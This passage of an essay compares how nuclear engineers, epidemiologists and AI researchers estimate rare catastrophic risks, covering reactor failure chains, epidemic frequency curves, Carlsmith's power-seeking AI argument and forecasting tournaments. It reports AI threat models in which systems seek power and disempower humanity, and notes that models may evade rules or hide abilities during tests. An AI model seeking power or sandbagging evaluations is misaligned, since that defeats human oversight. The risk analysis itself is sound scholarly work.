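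The interviewees broadly agreed that biological threats keep changing, and many pointed to travel, crowded cities, climate change and cheaper biotechnology. They were split on prevention. Some wanted to stop dangerous pathogens from emerging by improving farm hygiene and tightening laboratory security. Others wanted to make people less vulnerable through food, clean water and working health systems.

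Many also expected a catastrophe to require the same staff, laboratories and surveillance as ordinary outbreaks. A minority disagreed, and one of them compared ordinary outbreaks to a rainy day in Florida and a catastrophe to a major hurricane. If the minority is right, a country could handle ordinary outbreaks well and still be unprepared for a far larger one.

Interviewees criticized the term "global catastrophic biological risk" more than they praised it, calling it awkward, alarmist and hard to translate. Some feared it would look like a "boutique interest of the developed world", because it separated rare disasters from the infections that already devastate poorer countries. Many recommended stressing investments that would also help against today's diseases, such as malaria and cholera. They also advised advocates to offer solutions along with warnings, and to talk to finance ministers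 about jobs and growth. One interviewee objected strongly to presenting catastrophes as routine problems, since nobody would then fund special measures against them.

Schoch-Spana and colleagues concluded that advocates should use the word "pandemic" and illustrate the danger with a few scenarios. They suggested a fast natural pandemic such as influenza, a slow one such as HIV, a plant or animal disease that leads to famine, and an engineered human pathogen with no available treatment or vaccine. These scenarios would resemble a reactor's design basis, the set of accidents it is built to withstand, and could likewise leave people unprepared for a disaster outside the set.

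The study shows the range of expert opinion better than it shows how common each view is, because the team chose interviewees for their knowledge and mostly reported "many" or "some" rather than exact numbers. The interviews took place before COVID-19, which may have changed the interviewees' views.

### Working back from extinction

Existential risk scholars begin with the outcome partly because the worst event may have a cause nobody has experienced. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential disasters into four kinds of ending. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", people survive but can never develop further. "Shrieks" lead to an advanced future that is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", the things people value gradually disappear.

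To decide what to protect, researchers need to know what could cause a catastrophe as well as how it would end. Sundaram and Mani describe a method for connecting the two, which Shahar Avin and colleagues published in 2018. For each hazard, researchers ask which vital system would fail, how the damage would spread worldwide and why prevention would fail. For example, if nobody could deflect a large asteroid, the impact could create a dust cloud that spreads worldwide and blocks the sunlight crops need. Soot from a nuclear war could also threaten crops, so emergency food production would help in both cases.

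Some well-known work in the field omits these steps. Sundaram and Mani object that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) ranks pandemics as an extinction risk without considering how a pandemic would kill everyone. A nuclear regulator would not accept a safety analysis with such a gap. But if planners ignored every danger they could not yet trace from start to finish, they would miss some new ones.

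Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Reactor standards follow a similar principle, since the IAEA requires conditions with serious consequences to be very rare. Engineers, however, can often use equipment records and tests to estimate how rare those conditions are.

Price recognises that this principle could be taken too far. In "Pascal's mugging", someone demands attention for an extremely improbable threat by making the imagined harm large enough. Price replies that people should rely on expert judgement, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works only if people can identify the experts, which is difficult in a field without a recognised qualification.

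### Why extinction receives special weight

The classic argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first might rebuild a civilisation that could last for a very long time.

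With today's population of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Counting future generations makes the difference much larger. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lived for about a century, that would make 10^16 (ten million billion) lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

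The calculation depends on whether the loss of people who would never exist counts as a harm. Someone who thinks it does not can still regret the end of human culture, but has no reason to count 10^16 future lives as part of the loss. The calculation also depends on how likely survivors are to recover. If a war killed 99% of people and the survivors had a 90% chance of rebuilding, the war would still reduce the expected number of future lives by a tenth, or 10^15. A planner who accepts Bostrom's figures should therefore care a great deal about collapse as well as extinction.

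Public opinion does not match this ranking. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction but generally did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. The disagreement may therefore come partly from what people have in mind when they answer, and not only from their values.

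### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harm?

Giving extinction this much weight may lead people to neglect other problems. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning and adds that wealthy groups may focus on future suffering while ignoring people suffering now, especially in the global South. Some of the Johns Hopkins interviewees had the same worry about biological catastrophe.

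Price replies that regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk, and that neglecting either would make them less effective. He accepts that time and money are limited. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how defining "AI safety" as only preventing future catastrophes could shift those resources. Funders of safety research would automatically give low priority to present harms, and governments seeking safety advice would overlook the people who study those harms. AI companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

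The claim about public attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

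As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of these harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a small, uncertain rise of 0.11 points. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

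Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the potential impact of both about equally. Although a ten-point scale can hardly express the gap Parfit and Bostrom had in mind, the result suggests that the public does not widely share the special weight scholars give to extinction.

These experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, not how donors, universities or legislators divide their resources. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. A research fund with a fixed budget could move money from research on biased hiring software to research on loss of control even if the public stayed just as worried about bias.

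## Estimating the chance of events with little or no record

Once planners have chosen which disasters to prepare for, they must judge how likely each one is. A car insurer can do this by counting past claims. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for that, and the worst pandemics may come centuries apart. No two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Each field has developed its own way to estimate likelihood from few or no cases.

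### Tracing a reactor accident step by step

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident, such as a reactor core melting, into a chain of failures that more operators have seen, such as an emergency generator failing to start. An event tree follows an accident forward from its first event and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of all emergency power, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

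Take an illustrative plant that needs electricity to cool its fuel. The chance that it loses power from the grid in a given year is 0.03. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails with probability 0.03, and the chance that operators do not restore power in time is 0.1. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage through this chain is:

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0000027, or 2.7 in a million

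The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. A flood, a batch of bad fuel or a repeated maintenance error could disable both. Suppose 5% of generator failures have such a shared cause. The chance of losing both generators is then 0.05 × 0.03 for shared causes, plus (0.95 × 0.03)² for separate ones. The total is about 0.0023, up from 0.0009, which raises the result for the whole chain to about 7 in a million.

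Shared causes also limit the value of spare equipment. A third generator would make this accident 33 times less likely if all failures were independent, but it cuts the risk by only about a third if the shared causes disable all three machines. The tsunami at Fukushima was a shared cause on a much larger scale.

A full assessment covers thousands of such chains at three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would then escape from the containment building, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment. If the illustrative plant's containment failed in one out of ten core melts, the Level 1 estimate of 7 in a million would become 0.7 in a million at Level 2.

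### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, commissioned it to restore the credibility of civilian nuclear power after fallout from weapons tests had made the public uneasy about all nuclear technology. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With 100 reactors in the United States, that meant about one meltdown every 200 years.

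Critics soon found serious gaps in the study, which relied on uncertain data about equipment failures and overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission distanced itself from the results in early 1979.

That March, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident made the method more popular, even though regulators had just backed away from the study. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that several interacting equipment failures and human errors caused the accident. Engineers who checked plants only against a fixed list of severe accidents had struggled to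 foresee such a combination, but event trees were well suited to analysing it. The episode suggests that the method is better at finding weak points than at producing a reliable estimate of total risk.

### Predicted meltdowns and the record

Fuel has melted in five reactors in the three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The industry has accumulated more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. Counting these accidents gives a rate of roughly one per 6,700 reactor-years, while counting the reactors that melted gives roughly one per 4,000.

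| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores in the three best-known accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same accidents, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Core-melt accidents at power reactors up to 2011 | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| All events that damaged a core, up to 2021 | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The third row comes from Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, who added a British accident of 1967 and treated Fukushima as one event because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The fourth uses the wider definition in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

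All four rates are higher than the 1 in 20,000 that the Reactor Safety Study predicted. With only four accidents, chance could have distorted the observed rate, so Rose and Sweeting calculated a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 and excludes the prediction. If the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more accidents by 2011 would have been less than 1%.

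But the study examined typical American reactors, and the worldwide record includes a Soviet design without a proper containment building. American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011 and had one meltdown by Rose and Sweeting's count. At the rate the study predicted, the chance of at least one meltdown by then was about 17%. The American record therefore does not refute the study, but it is too short to test it well.

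Later assessments also differed from one another. Rose and Sweeting list results from a 1980 German study and a 1990 American study of five plants. The average estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 reactor-years to 1 in 2,900.

Manufacturers now give far lower figures. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, puts the core damage frequency of the best operating plants at about 1 in a million and of planned ones at almost 1 in 10 million. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who calls such estimates "misleading" because experience has been so much worse.

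Ramana's comparison is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it can't show how safe a new design is, because nearly all of that experience comes from old reactors. Waiting isn't a practical way to confirm the manufacturers' figures either. To show with 95% confidence that a design has less than one meltdown per million reactor-years, it would have to run for about 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown. Today's world fleet of roughly 440 reactors would take almost 7,000 years to run that long.

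Engineers can learn more from minor failures, which are far more common. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) collects about 900 anomalies, incidents and accidents, which analysts can use to see how often the first steps towards a serious accident occur. The records are uneven, however. In the longer of two lists that Rose and Sweeting examined, known incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, which suggests that operators were learning. The shorter list showed no clear decline after the first few years. The longer list also had 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 if the American rate had matched that of other countries. American plants may have had more accidents, or American authorities and journalists may have reported more of them.

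### Modelling an outbreak that has begun

Epidemiologists face two separate problems: how far a known outbreak will spread, and how often a new disease will cause a catastrophe.

They use transmission models for the first. The simplest type divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. Infections rise when infected people meet susceptible ones, and fall as people recover or die. A key quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

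Suppose 100 people have a new virus, almost nobody is immune and the reproduction number is 2. New cases double with each round of infection and reach about 102,000 in the tenth. If the true number is 1.6, the tenth round has only about 11,000. An error of a fifth in one early measurement changes the forecast ninefold. If school closures and isolation bring the number down to 0.8, the tenth round has about 11 cases and the outbreak is dying out.

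Health officials can correct such a model every week as new cases arrive, an advantage that reactor engineers and AI researchers lack. But the model starts from an existing outbreak, so it can't show how often outbreaks will occur.

### Fitting a curve to four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a list of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how often extreme ones occur. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 influenza, the most intense on record, killed 5.7 people per thousand each year.

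Small epidemics were much more common than large ones, but epidemic intensity has a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases become rarer only slowly. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so some adults are 20% taller than average but none is ten times taller. On the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, the chance of exceeding a high intensity *i* is proportional to *i* to the power of −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about one-fifth as likely.

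The curve gives the chance that an epidemic is extreme once it has begun. To get a yearly risk, Marani and colleagues combined this chance with the number of epidemics that start each year. For example, using rounded numbers close to theirs, if each new epidemic has a 0.35% chance of matching 1918 and 0.7 epidemics begin in an average year, the yearly chance is 0.0035 × 0.7, or about 0.25%. That is about once in 400 years.

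Their own estimate for an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 is also once in 400 years at present, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. Around 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, it was once in 91 years. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, such an epidemic could occur once in 127 years.

Marani and colleagues obtained the stated range by randomly changing the recorded intensities by up to 50%, so it allows for errors in the historical records but not for a wrong choice of method. A standard method that assumes a constant rate of epidemics gave 235 years from the same data.

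Their summary also gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, taken as 100 years. This figure assumes eight times as many deaths as COVID-19 actually caused, because models suggested that some countries would have had up to that many without lockdowns and other measures. A pandemic that deadly would occur on average once in 209 years. One with COVID-19's actual death rate would occur once in 59 years, which gives a lifetime chance of about 82%.

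Marani and colleagues left out continuing epidemics, such as HIV, and those after 1945, because vaccines and drugs had ended many of them. Their estimates therefore describe diseases that spread without modern medicine. They are useful for judging how often a severe threat might arise naturally, but they poorly predict how many people would die today.

The curve becomes much less reliable beyond the worst case on record. In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would now occur more often than once every 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. Killing half the world's population in a year would require an intensity almost 90 times that of 1918. The data don't show that the curve keeps its shape at such intensities. Extreme pandemics may be rarer than the curve implies, because a pathogen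 that kills its hosts quickly may infect fewer new ones. Engineered pathogens could make them more common, since the record contains none.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A simple way to turn 81 quiet years into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the 18th century. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it happens in the next trial is:

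(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next year by adding 1 to the number of years in which it has happened and dividing by the number of years observed plus 2. With no use of nuclear weapons in 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. They also keep the estimate above zero when the event has not happened yet.

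The record is good evidence against a high constant risk. If the yearly chance had been 10%, the chance of getting through 81 years without the event would have been only 1 in 5,000. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between low risks. The chance of 81 years without the event is 44% at a yearly risk of 1% and 92% at 0.1%, so the record would not be surprising in either case.

The 1.2% therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common choice, which gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities, halves the estimate to 0.6%. The rule also leaves out everything else known about the subject, so it would give the same 1.2% for any other event that has not happened in 81 years, however implausible.

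The rule's assumption of a constant yearly risk is just as doubtful. The danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was surely greater than in an ordinary year, and the number of nuclear powers has grown from one to nine. The estimate also covers any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, including a single small one on a battlefield. The chance of a war that threatens civilisation must be lower, but the rule can't show by how much.

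Even a long record without disaster may be misleading when the disaster would kill everyone. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an objection that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised about experiments that might destroy the Earth. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see no such disasters in its past, whether these were common or rare. This problem matters less for nuclear war, which would usually leave survivors to record it.

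Reactor engineers would not rely on a count like this if they could examine the parts of the system. Analysts can partly do this for nuclear war by estimating how often crises occur and how often they escalate. But the most important step is a leader's decision under pressure, which no one can test the way an engineer tests a generator.

### Multiplying judgments about AI

AI researchers have no list of past catastrophes and no failure rates for the parts of a future system, but they can divide the problem into steps and judge how likely each one is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a clear example. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science or persuasion), make plans to reach goals, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The worry is that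 such systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
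| Some of them seek power and do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

The arithmetic resembles the generator example, but the evidence for each number is much weaker. Carlsmith calls the estimates "unstable" and says they should be "held very lightly". With low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. If both 40% figures rise to 60%, the total more than doubles, to about 12%. A reader who now considers the first premise certain, but keeps the other original figures, gets about 8%.

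Carlsmith also discusses how a long chain of premises can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too little probability. This is the same mistake as treating two generators as independent. In the earlier example, if the first generator has failed, shared causes raise the chance that the second has also failed from 3% to almost 8%. Many people are also reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Finally, an AI system might seize power in a way that does not fit all six premises, so the true risk could be higher than the product.

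To check for such effects, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he already knew the first answer and deliberately kept the numbers consistent.

Two other doubts point towards a lower risk. Carlsmith has a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. The estimate is most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who differ about the total can find out whether they disagree about, say, how hard it is to make AI safe or how well society could respond after the first serious damage.

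### Borrowing methods from older industries

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to estimate risk more rigorously. They define risk modelling as mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. They argue that most AI companies do only a small part of this. For example, a company may measure how well a model answers questions about computer hacking, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself.

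The paper compares five industries and finds that all of them combine estimates of probability with checks that set probability aside.

| Industry | A check that sets likelihood aside | How the industry uses probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand every design-basis accident | To estimate the overall risk from thousands of accident chains |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | To rank hazards by likelihood and severity |
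| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses mainly by severity | To estimate yearly financial losses |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a severe recession on paper | To estimate how large a loss is on a very bad day |
| Submarines | Builders must prove by tests and measurements that the hull stays watertight | Only for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

The United States Navy's submarine programme is the strictest. It does not certify a vessel on the basis of probability estimates, because nobody can verify the estimates. Inspectors want test results and records of where each part came from.

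Cybersecurity may be a closer match for AI. Companies often keep attacks secret, so data are scarce, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. A model that treats 100 failed attacks as 100 independent trials will understate the risk, because the attackers may have learned from each failure.

Where data are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgment. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of the group's reasons and then revise their answers. This reduces the influence of loud or senior people. Analysts can also enter a range instead of one number for each step in the chain. A computer can then run the chain thousands of times with values from those ranges, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

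The paper describes an attempt to connect such judgments to measurements. Malcolm Murray, a co-author, showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. This improves on reporting a test score alone because it produces a probability of something harmful. But the estimate is still an opinion, and an expert who is well calibrated on ordinary attacks may not be well calibrated on unprecedented ones. Forecasting tournaments can test some of this skill, though mainly on questions that resolve within a few years.

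Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods fit AI badly, and they explain why. Reactor engineers work from a blueprint and known physical laws, whereas AI developers train a model on data and understand little of how it works inside. People can use the same model in countless settings, so nobody can list every accident it must withstand. Models sometimes find ways around rules, and they may hide abilities during tests. Researchers also can't safely stage a real loss of control to see how often it happens.

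They conclude from this that AI needs firm guarantees as well as probabilities, and they call for more research into provably safe systems. They also argue that the probability of some harms "must be zero". No industry in their comparison achieves that. A nuclear plant can pass every test against its design basis and still be hit by a tsunami larger than the design basis assumed. A mathematical proof about an AI system would have a similar limit, because it would cover only the properties and conditions its writers specified.

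### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculation can also give a very low number because it contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a report which puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

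The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it has a serious flaw.

In their example, the report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

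The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Errors can occur in the underlying theory, the model or the arithmetic. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

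Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the risk from one such process at an American collider below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the physicists had calculated. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimate to less than one in a trillion.

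*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

The best protection against a flaw in one safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. CERN's physicists gave several arguments that tiny black holes made in its collider would not threaten the Earth. Theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. As with layers of protection at a reactor, using several arguments works well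 only if they do not share a weakness.

The formula has a weakness too. Its result depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. A collider may be safe even if the proof of its safety is wrong. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 1,000, the correction becomes negligible. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but argue that nobody should assume a tiny one without a reason.

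The correction is easier to defend for reactors, because past accidents give a rough idea of what happens when an analysis misses something. Suppose a manufacturer calculates a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has left out a major cause of accidents and the true frequency is 1 in 10,000. The overall estimate is about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the manufacturer's figure. A regulator might do more good by looking for missing causes than by asking for a more precise calculation.

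Carlsmith's 5% is different because it is not tiny, and if the argument is mistaken, the true risk could be higher or lower. Suppose the argument has a 60% chance of being broadly sound. If the risk is zero when the argument is wrong, the total falls to 3%. If the risk is 20% in that case, because of other routes to disaster, the total rises to 11%.

Price argues that rough numbers like these are still worth using, since doing nothing is also a choice. This reasonably justifies using Carlsmith's 5% estimate to decide whether AI deserves serious precautions. But the estimate is still not comparable to a core damage frequency, because engineers can check many of the failure rates behind that frequency against records of equipment failures.

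## What the fields forecast when asked the same questions

A core damage frequency, an epidemic curve and a chain of judgments about AI measure different things, so they are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking people from every field the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run most of these studies. It usually compares specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

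### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's best-known study ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers later combined each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again.

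A correct forecast of human extinction can't be rewarded, so for questions that reach beyond 2030 the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. There is evidence that people who do well at this "reciprocal scoring" also make better short-range forecasts. Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the AI results, cautions that the link may not hold for long-range forecasts.

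The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

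The table gives the medians for each hazard. The specialists are only those experts who worked on that hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Biological extinction | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI extinction, and far more about biological extinction. But only seven biology specialists answered the question on biological extinction, compared with 13 nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists on theirs. The organisers also kept the biological question out of the debates, for fear that participants would spread dangerous ideas about engineered pathogens.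 Williams, who co-wrote the biological summary, adds that the two groups gave fairly similar chances for specific routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a biological attack. The routes the tournament asked about therefore don't clearly explain the specialists' higher total.

The teams' written notes help explain the nuclear results. Some forecasters counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, because the bombings of 1945 killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted those bombings as one or two relevant events. One team found that this choice could change the forecast tenfold or more. The Forecasting Research Institute also found deep disagreement about nuclear winter, which may be why the gap is wider for extinction than for catastrophe.

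The groups' forecasts were closer where they had historical data to work from. Both expected the WHO to declare about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Their forecasts were also fairly close on whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Most teams started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports lower final forecasts, 8% from experts and 4% from superforecasters, and considers both reasonable adjustments for modern medicine.

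### Why months of debate changed few minds

The organisers expected discussion to narrow the gap and paid participants for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had moved much after four months. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no one can soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this account. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

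Participants offered more practical explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts in McCluskey's groups. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, remembered waiting more than a week for replies from team-mates they knew only by username.

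### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

A follow-up study removed some of these obstacles. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It covered only AI and used video calls as well as written discussion. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

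The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics.

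Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did the groups disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to become far better than people at everything that matters
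- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond to the danger

Because of these differences, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

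The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both are broad analogies, and a few more years of evidence about AI might not settle which is better.

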